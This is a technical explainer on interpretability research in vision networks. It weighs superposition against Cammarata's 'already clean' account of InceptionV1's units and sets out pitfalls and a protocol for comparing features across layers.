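| 60° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 240° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 300° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone who studied unit C alone would find that it responds to curves at 60°, 180° and 300°, a puzzling combination. But a unit in the next layer can still detect the 0° curve by calculating

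max(0, A + B − 1)

This gives 1 for a curve at 0° and 0 for a curve at any other orientation. No unit in the layer responds to only one orientation, but the four units together distinguish all six orientations.

The scheme fails when several features are present at the same position. Curves at 60° and 240° together activate all four units, so the formula gives 1 although there is no curve at 0°. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. When the features are rare enough, units can represent many more features than there are units. Ten units form 45 pairs, so in principle they could represent 45 features this way.

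A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition. A network with spare units might still use one of them for two purposes, perhaps because of how it was initialized. Superposition also doesn't have to affect every unit in a layer. *Curve Detectors* argues that any second function of the ten units it studies would have to be rare, while "double curve" units in the same layer respond to two very different orientations.

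Olah and colleagues based their case for superposition partly on the car detector in mixed4c. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread information about cars over several units that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that this saves units, since later layers could recover that information from the units' combined activity.

### What sparse autoencoders find among the curve units

If superposition is correct, researchers should be able to recover the separate features from the mixed units. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting a layer's activity x as

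x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that pattern is present. The vector b is a constant. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty,

λ · Σ fᵢ(x) · |dᵢ|

which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero for any one input. A larger λ makes the description sparser but less accurate.

In the study of missing curve detectors, Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the 5-by-5 branch, which contains the curve units, and allowed up to 768 features, eight times the branch's 96 units. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of response to avoid judging features only by the ones that produced the strongest responses.

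Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the known curve units, which gives better evidence than names based on photographs. Some features closely matched those units. Others responded to orientations between theirs, filling several gaps in the original family.

Unit 359, a double-curve unit, was mainly involved in three features. Two of them each responded to one of its curves, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger.

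That trend has another possible explanation, because the penalty can be lower when a shared feature is split into separate ones. Suppose the activity for a left curve has a part of length 3 that it shares with right curves and, at right angles to that, a part of length 4 that is its own. Describing the activity with a shared feature and a separate one gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single "left curve" feature gives only √(3² + 4²) = 5. A stronger penalty would therefore replace the shared feature with separate ones even if the network itself used the shared part. The split does show that the two curves produce different patterns across the branch, so later units could distinguish them.

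Other units also split into separate features. Unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, seemed to combine a general boundary feature with one for fur boundaries at the same orientation. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers couldn't place in any family, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. If that decomposition is right, polysemantic units exist in the second layer as well as in the layers that detect objects.

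Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and offers examples without trying to show how common they are. Training on one branch also left out information from the others. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5-by-5 branch, and the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the results for curves are probably more reliable than those for other features.

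The researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder can use, so the number of curve features is not in itself a discovery about the network. If orientation is continuous in this layer, as Fel and colleagues argue, a larger autoencoder could keep dividing it into narrower ranges. The gap-filling features would then show that the units jointly represent the missing orientations, but not that the network has a separate concept for each.

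### The argument that the units were never tangled

Nick Cammarata, who had studied both the curve detectors and the cat-and-car unit, now rejects superposition as the explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1's late layers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata instead blames an architecture that made those layers learn badly and weak tools for examining them. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) dates the essay to 15 October 2026.

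The cat-and-car unit responds to V-shaped outlines, according to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay. Examples include the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces lower its value.

Cammarata reached this conclusion by changing the feature visualisation method so that the optimised images activated the unit more as real photographs do, and by studying what suppresses the unit as well as what excites it. On this view, the whiskers and fur in the earlier images were a side effect of optimisation, which easily drifts towards cats and dogs because ImageNet has so many photographs of them.

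A V is two straight lines that meet at an angle, so this would make the unit a kind of corner detector, many layers after the small corner units of conv2d2. Its semantic level would then be much lower than "cat face" suggests, and its selectivity might be much higher. A corner detector in such a late layer is plausible, since Pospisil and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that responded to upward points, including wolf ears and steeples.

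The new description doesn't fully explain the whiskers, though. Optimisation adds things to an image because they raise the unit's response, so whiskers and fur probably excite the unit to some extent, even if the V is the main cause.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that seemed to hide a car among dog units. 雷峰网 reports that tracing and ablation experiments led to these units being relabeled as detectors of symmetrical objects that face the camera. Both dogs and cars can fit that description, and the information passes on to later units for both. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the combination that was supposed to contain the hidden car, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

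This is a serious objection to the original example, because superposition is useful to a network only if later units can separate the features again. It applies less to the double-curve units, which are different units in an earlier layer.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, almost none of its units were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes of the kind that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer are now easy to interpret. Units were also broadly interpretable in versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller versions, one unit might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate units for different kinds.

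If a shortage of units had caused the confusion, changing the architecture without adding units shouldn't have removed it. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the superposition account. But the two percentages don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because the methods changed too. 雷峰网 reports that even the original InceptionV1 looks much more interpretable with the new methods. A fair comparison would apply the same methods to both networks and have people judge the units without knowing which network they came from.

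"Easily interpretable" also needs a definition, but the essay's opening summary gives none for the vision models. Cammarata discusses the problem for language models, where the share of units that respond to only one thing depends on how many weak responses a researcher counts and what they consider "one thing". The same choices would affect a vision model. For example, unit 379, the best-studied curve detector, looks far more selective when only its strong responses count.

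Cammarata also tested the effect of giving a layer far fewer units. 雷峰网 reports that the experiment cut mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The news report describes all 480 as curve-detecting units, but only 30 were curve-related; 480 is the size of the whole layer. InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass the layer, so all information had to pass through the ten units. All ten were reportedly interpretable. One unit for "curves and rings" replaced the original ten curve detectors, and two units covered many kinds of circle.

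This fits the idea that a network with fewer units learns broader concepts. It is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because superposition works only when features rarely occur together. Almost every image position has some colour, texture and contour, so mixing these features in only ten units might cause too much interference to be useful. The account also doesn't give the squeezed network's accuracy. If the network classified photographs badly, it may have failed to learn most of the original features.

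A single response from the curve-and-ring unit can't show which way a curve bends, so the squeezed network either lost that information or kept it in the combined activity of several units. Keeping it across several units would look a lot like superposition, even if each unit had a sensible name.

### Growing by association

Cammarata accepts that some units respond to more than one thing. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed units to "recursive generalization", in which a unit starts with one concept during training and then spreads to related ones, as a branch grows smaller branches. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed the units that were hardest to interpret, they seemed to spread in this way.

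雷峰网 gives an example of a unit whose responses extend from rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli. Each step makes sense, although the first and last concepts have little in common.

A chain of such loose steps could connect almost anything. Cats and cars, for instance, are both common on streets, and a car's two headlights resemble a cat's bright eyes. To test the explanation, researchers could have people or a model link randomly chosen pairs of concepts, then check whether the chains between concepts in real units are clearly shorter. Tracking a unit during training provides stronger evidence, because the order in which it starts responding to each concept can contradict a proposed chain.

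A unit that responds to both rapeseed and broccoli isn't selective for either. Cammarata's explanation, if it is right, helps researchers understand such a unit but doesn't make it a better detector of one concept.

### Replies, and evidence from language models

Much of the public argument has been about language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes critical responses to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda also thinks the post stretches the word "readable"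 too far.

These objections are to the essay's broader conclusions, not to the V shape, the retrained InceptionV1 or the squeezed layer. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

Several studies have since tested the claims about language models. The "neurons" in these models are hidden units in the fully connected blocks of a transformer, so they don't apply a filter across an image. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job when positive and negative responses are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons give as sparse a description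 as the features of sparse autoencoders.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the companion paper took its sparsity figures from a single model. That paper kept only the most active neurons for each word or word fragment and measured how much worse the predictions became. inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A larger model may therefore be sparser and still take more work to explain.

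The most useful idea for vision comes from Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which looks at what each neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

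An image unit could have a similar explanation. The outgoing weights of the cat-and-car unit might show that later units use it in the same way for cats and cars, for example as evidence of a pointed outline.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be right about different places in a network. Linsefors expects superposition in the stream of information that connects a transformer's layers, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons themselves. InceptionV1 has no such stream, but it has 1-by-1 filters that compress a layer's output before passing it to wider filters. *Visualizing Weights* describes these compressed channels as often polysemantic. If the analogy holds, InceptionV1 could have curve units that respond only to curves and still mix features in the compressed channels between them.

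### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

The two accounts make sense of different results:

| Result | Superposition | Cammarata's account |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features fill gaps between curve units | Expected, if combinations of units represent the missing orientations | Possible, but the autoencoder may be dividing up a continuous range |
| Unit 359 responds to two curves | Two features share a unit | The unit spread from one curve to a related one |
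| Unit 55 responds to cats and cars | Two unrelated features share a unit | Both contain a V shape |
| Changing the architecture makes the last layer legible | Hard to explain by lack of units alone | Expected, if the late layers had learned badly |
| A layer with ten units has broad, nameable units | Possible, if the features occur together too often to share units | Expected |

雷峰网 also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded to a range of things several times wider than the original units' range, which led Cammarata to suspect that the autoencoders had created the features. This conflicts with Gorton's examples, in which the features were more precise than the units. The disagreement should be fairly easy to resolve for curves, because researchers can measure how many degrees of orientation each unit and each feature responds to. They could also train an autoencoder on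 an untrained copy of InceptionV1 to see how many tidy features the method produces when the network has learned nothing.

The same comparison would be useful in a newer network. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on the final stage of a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft. If Cammarata's account is right, people would find the ConvNeXt's own units about as easy to interpret as the autoencoder's features.

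Researchers should test the cat-and-car unit as they did the curve detectors. They could draw plain Vs in different sizes, angles and colours, and edit photographs to make a cat's face rounder or the front of a car flatter. If the unit detects a V, the drawings should excite it strongly and the edits should weaken its response. If it combines separate detectors for cats and cars, a round-faced cat should still excite it.

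The squeezed version of mixed3b allows a more direct test of superposition itself. Researchers could show it drawn curves and train a simple classifier to identify each curve's orientation from the responses of all ten units. If the classifier succeeds even though no single unit distinguishes the orientations, they could change the combined activity to match a different orientation and check whether later units respond as if the curve had been rotated.

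## What limits comparisons between layers

Even if every unit had a correct label, a difference between two layers might not be caused by depth. Layers also differ in receptive field, number of units, resolution and wiring, and any of these can create or hide a trend.

### Receptive fields

AlexNet's receptive fields widen from 11 pixels in the first convolutional layer to 163 in the fifth. This difference limits what early units can detect and can also change how people judge later ones. If researchers crop each example image to the unit's receptive field, the crop for a fifth-layer unit may contain a whole dog even though the unit responds only to a patch of fur. People may then call that unit a dog detector but call an early unit that responds to the same fur a texture detector.

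The size of drawn shapes can also bias comparisons between layers. Large drawings put early units at a disadvantage, as the V4 shapes did in AlexNet's first layer. Shrinking the drawings to suit early units can hide a real improvement with depth, because a later unit that responds most strongly to a curve with a radius of 60 pixels may barely respond to a tiny one.

Units in different layers can have receptive fields of the same size. In InceptionV1, the widest branch of mixed3a and the narrowest branch of mixed3b both cover 59 pixels. But the mixed3a branch specialises in colour, so comparing the two would control for receptive field size but introduce colour as a confound. Calculated sizes are also only a rough guide to which pixels influence a unit. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly each pixel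 influenced units in a ResNet, and found that the influential region stayed highly local and grew only gradually with depth.

### The number of units

A layer can have more object units than the one before it even though they make up a smaller share of the layer. If one layer has 40 object units out of 256 and the next has 60 out of 512, the number rises by half but the share falls from 15.6% to 11.7%. The share is more useful for describing a typical unit, though the count is a better guide to how many kinds of object the layer might cover.

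Layer size also affects how much detail a layer passes on. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested nine ImageNet networks, including GoogLeNet. They tried to reconstruct patches of each convolutional layer's input from its output, and scored the result as

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the input)

In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1 in the first layer with filters wider than 1 by 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last such layer. Compression predicted the score more consistently than depth did, so the fall may not mean that deeper layers discard detail as they become more abstract. Compression here is the number of directions needed to describe 98% of the variation in a layer's input, divided by the layer's number of output units. Layers with enough outputs scored near 1 at any depth.

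The rank correlation between depth and the score was −0.81 in GoogLeNet, but only −0.28 and not statistically significant in ResNet-50, where narrow and wide layers alternate. Anyone who studied only GoogLeNet could easily attribute an effect to depth when it was due to compression.

### Cut-offs and strongest images

Changing the IoU cut-off can reverse the ranking of two layers. Suppose half the units in layer A have an IoU of 0.05 with some object and the rest have 0, while every unit in layer B has 0.035. With Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, half of A's units count as object detectors and none of B's do. With a cut-off of 0.03, half of A's units and all of B's count. Bau and colleagues found that their ranking of networks stayed the same when they changed the cut-off, but the ranking of layers within a network might not.

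Displays of a unit's strongest images have a less obvious bias. On a 224-pixel image, a conv2d2 unit responds at 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, but a mixed4a unit responds at only 14 × 14 = 196, so the conv2d2 unit's nine strongest crops come from 16 times as many candidates. Choosing from more candidates tends to make a unit look more selective, which favours early layers. Crop size has the opposite effect, because later layers have larger crops, which more often contain an object that people can name.

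### Problems with optimised images

Optimised images avoid the limits of a photograph collection, but they aren't equally reliable for every layer. To show how misleading they can be, Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimised image and switches between two units accordingly. In one example, the resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. When they changed the optimised images for the whole last layer in this way, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the optimised images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy.

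The warning matters even if ordinary networks don't contain such circuits. In the unmodified InceptionV1, the mismatch between optimised images and photographs lessened only in the last third of the layers, so the quality of the evidence from optimised images can vary with depth.

Pictures from two layers can also differ partly because the researcher used different settings to make them. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, turned off the usual random shifting of the image for some early layers and used larger shifts in later ones, because large shifts often prevented the optimisation from exciting a unit strongly.

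### Why "layer 3" has no fixed meaning

AlexNet's layers form a single sequence, so every unit in its third layer comes after two convolutions. In InceptionV1, a branch of a mixed layer contains one or two convolutions, so units in the same named layer can be at different depths. By the output of mixed3b, the fifth named layer, information has passed through five to seven convolutions.

Residual networks, or ResNets, make the numbering even less informative. Each block adds its result to its own input:

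yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the output of block i and fᵢ is the computation inside it. The first term is a skip connection, which carries earlier activity forward unchanged. Information can go through each block or around it, so n blocks provide 2ⁿ paths. Three blocks provide eight paths: one that skips every block, three that use one block, three that use two, and one that uses all three.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted parts of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Deleting any one layer from a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from a 54-block ResNet usually made no noticeable difference, although blocks that reduced the resolution mattered more. Swapping more blocks in the ResNet increased errors gradually.

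More than 95% of the paths through that ResNet use between 19 and 35 of its 54 blocks. The experiments show that a block's position is a poor measure of how much processing its output has undergone. They don't show that early and late blocks do the same thing, since errors rose as the blocks' order became more scrambled.

Later work followed individual units through the skip connections. Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, compared a unit's response to two images, one optimised for the version of the unit entering a block and one for what the block adds:

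mix ratio = response to the first image / response to the second

A high ratio means that the earlier feature passes through the block, and a low ratio means that the block overwrites it. When the ratio is near 1, the output responds to both the earlier feature and the one the block computes. Blocks that reduce the resolution mostly overwrite their inputs, while most other blocks have a wider range of ratios. Two units in the same layer can therefore hold features that the network computed at different depths.

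Mixing can also produce scale invariance. In the 2025 study, Longon found units that combine a small version of a feature from the skip connection with a larger version from the block. One block had 23 of these units and a later one had 46, but the later block had twice as many units overall, so the share was 18% in both. Three of the seven blocks tested had none, including the last two, so scale invariance of this kind didn't rise steadily with depth. Ablating these units harmed accuracy on enlarged photographs slightly more than ablating other units did, relative to the effect on ordinary photographs.

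### Matching layers by their activity

Instead of relying on layer numbers, researchers can look for layers that respond similarly to the same images. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. In its simplest form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of two layers' responses, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and each unit's average subtracted from its column. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that both layers arrange the images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale.

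The researchers trained ten copies of a 10-layer network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. The similarity measure CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 15.1% for several older methods based on canonical correlation. CKA also revealed layers that did little. When the researchers repeated each layer eight times, more than half the layers closely resembled the last one, and the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising less than halfway through the network.

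In 2021, Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare ResNets with vision transformers. The lower half of 60 ResNet layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's layers. The transformers' early and late layers were also more alike than those of the ResNets, and skip connections were an important reason. When the researchers trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block no longer resembled those after it.

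The size of a layer can also distort these scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even unrelated layers get a positive score if they have many units and the test uses few images. For unrelated random responses from two layers with d units each, tested on n images, ordinary CKA is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,000 images, that gives 0.20 for 256 units and 0.34 for 512, so unrelated layers look more alike the wider they are. The estimator that Raghu and colleagues used is designed to remove this bias.

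Searching for the best match adds another bias, because a deeper network offers more chances for a high score. Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the images in one table, repeating the whole search, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

CKA can't show which concepts two layers share. Its score also doesn't change when a layer's activations are rotated, so it can't distinguish a layer of selective units from one that spreads the same information across units that each respond to a mix of concepts.

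### Where simple and complex features appear

A feature found in a late layer may have been available much earlier. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied this in a ResNet-50. They extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activity of the layer just before the output, and tested how well a linear decoder could predict each one from earlier layers. A feature's complexity is

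K(z) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I(layer ℓ → z)

where z is the feature, n is the number of layers tested and I is the information about z that the decoder can extract from layer ℓ. If I is scaled so that 1 is perfect, a colour feature with scores of 0.9 in all four of four layers has a complexity of 0.1. An ear feature with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 has a complexity of 0.7.

The simple features included grass, sky, lines and blurred backgrounds, while the complex ones included ears, whiskers, insect legs and curves. Classing curves as complex seems to conflict with the presence of curve detectors as early as InceptionV1's fifth layer, but a curve feature just before the output may require much more than one arc at one position.

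The researchers then compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After about the third block, the skip connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The network built the complex ones gradually, using both the blocks and the skip connections. The last layers therefore contain both simple and complex features, and counting them all would underestimate how much the features new to each layer change with depth.

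The measure assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear decoder to read. If an early layer holds the information in another form, the feature will seem more complex than it is. Because the study began with features near the output, it also leaves out anything the network computed early and then discarded.

Features can become available in earlier layers as training continues. The average complexity of the most important 1% of features fell during training, so the features found in a layer depend partly on how long the network has been trained.

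Another measure of complexity gives a different profile. *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023) scores each layer of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and finds that complexity peaks in the middle layers. One explanation it offers is that the last layers combine many simple features into complex ones. A layer's total complexity could then fall while its individual features become more complex.

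### What untrained networks show

A trend with depth can appear before a network has learned anything. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and looked for responses that were significantly stronger to faces than to other objects. They counted each position of a channel separately, so one filter could supply many "units" in their sense. On average, across 100 random networks, the share rose at every layer:

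| Convolutional layer | Face-selective share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% |
| 2 | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.491% |
| 4 | 0.534% |
| 5 | 0.579% |

The fifth-layer units responded less to scrambled faces, so local face parts alone don't explain the result. Wider receptive fields and repeated filtering can evidently produce some selectivity without learning, so a similar rise in selectivity in a trained network would be weak evidence that training had built a hierarchy.

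The right baseline also depends on the layer. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network matched activity in early human visual areas better than a trained one did. It scored lowest in two later areas, though the differences in the last one were too small to be conclusive. Subtracting the same average baseline from every layer would distort a pattern like this.

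Evidence from language models shows why the choice of score matters. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders sometimes got similar interpretability scores on trained and random models, even though the features became more complex in later layers only in the trained models.

### Whether depth itself produces abstraction

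Mathematical analysis can isolate the effect of depth in a way that experiments on real networks cannot. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyses networks without ReLUs, in which every layer only multiplies and adds. The inputs vary in two properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue).

To measure the abstraction of shape, they subtract a layer's average activity for red circles from its average for red squares, which gives a direction u(red). They do the same for blue objects to get u(blue). The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

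α = u(red) · u(blue) / (|u(red)| · |u(blue)|)

If α = 1, changing a circle to a square changes the layer's activity in the same direction whatever the colour. If α = 0, the directions for the two colours are at right angles. The same formula also scores the inputs and the targets (the outputs the network should learn to produce).

For a network with L hidden layers, they prove that the final hidden layer's score after long training satisfies

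artanh α(final) = [artanh α(inputs) + L · artanh α(targets)] / (L + 1)

The function artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent and stretches the scale near 1. On that scale, the result is a weighted average, and each extra layer gives the targets more weight:

| Hidden layers | Inputs 0.2, targets 0.9 | Inputs 0.9, targets 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

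So depth raises abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the opposite case, it lowers it.

Whether a classifier's labels meet this condition depends on the concept. If a network must distinguish dogs from cats both indoors and outdoors, the labels are the same in both places, so the targets have a score of 1. The formula then gives a perfect final score at any depth. But if red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles are four separate categories, each with its own output, the target directions for shape are at right angles and the score is 0. Depth then reduces any positive abstraction in the inputs. ImageNet's separate categories for dog breeds resemble this case for any property that several breeds share.

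The proof also assumes that the four combinations are equally common, that the output weights are always optimal, and that the layers grow in step during training. Adding ReLUs changes the result. Yang and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, a ReLU cannot increase positive abstraction and generally weakens it. With ReLUs, the inputs also matter more than in linear networks.

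Still, small ResNets trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes matched the theory's main prediction. Networks with more layers had more abstract final layers, and in an eight-layer network abstraction rose from layer to layer. This supports the theory even where its strict assumptions don't hold, though classifying a few simple shapes is a much simpler task than recognising 1,000 categories in photographs.

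The score is closest to invariance, since it measures whether one distinction stays the same when something else changes. It doesn't measure semantic level, because a layer could represent "red or blue" with perfect abstraction even though colour is a low-level property. It also doesn't measure the selectivity of units, because rotating a layer's activity can change how selective each unit is but leaves every angle, and therefore the score, unchanged.

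### A protocol for a fair comparison

Researchers could compare conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a in InceptionV1 as follows:

1. **Match the receptive fields.** Measure the region that actually influences each unit, and compare units with similar regions. Test every unit with drawings of a fixed size and again with drawings scaled to its region. Report the branches separately.
2. **Report shares as well as counts.** Also draw equal random samples of units from each layer, so that a wide layer doesn't match more concepts merely because it has more units. Repeat the test on several networks trained from different starting weights.
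3. **Include shapes among the labels.** To fill the gap in Network Dissection's labels, add edges, lines, corners, curves and circles to the usual textures, parts and objects, and don't tell the people who judge the units which layer each one comes from.
4. **Use the whole range of responses.** Sample images from every level of activation, including zero and the negative values before the ReLU. Weight the results by how common each level is, and measure selectivity separately from tolerance of position, size, rotation and colour.
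5. **Use two random baselines.** Give the whole network random weights to find out what the architecture produces by itself. Then randomise one layer at a time while keeping the trained layers before it, as Spiridonov and colleagues did, to measure what that layer's own training adds.
6. **Test causes.** Round off a corner, straighten a curve or replace an object's texture, and check whether the unit's response changes as its label predicts. Then ablate units with a given label, and compare the damage with that from ablating equally active units without it.
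7. **Repeat the comparison in other architectures.** Use VGG-16, which has a single path, and a ResNet, in which researchers can separate what each block adds from what the skip connection carries. Plot the results against receptive field and path length as well as layer number.
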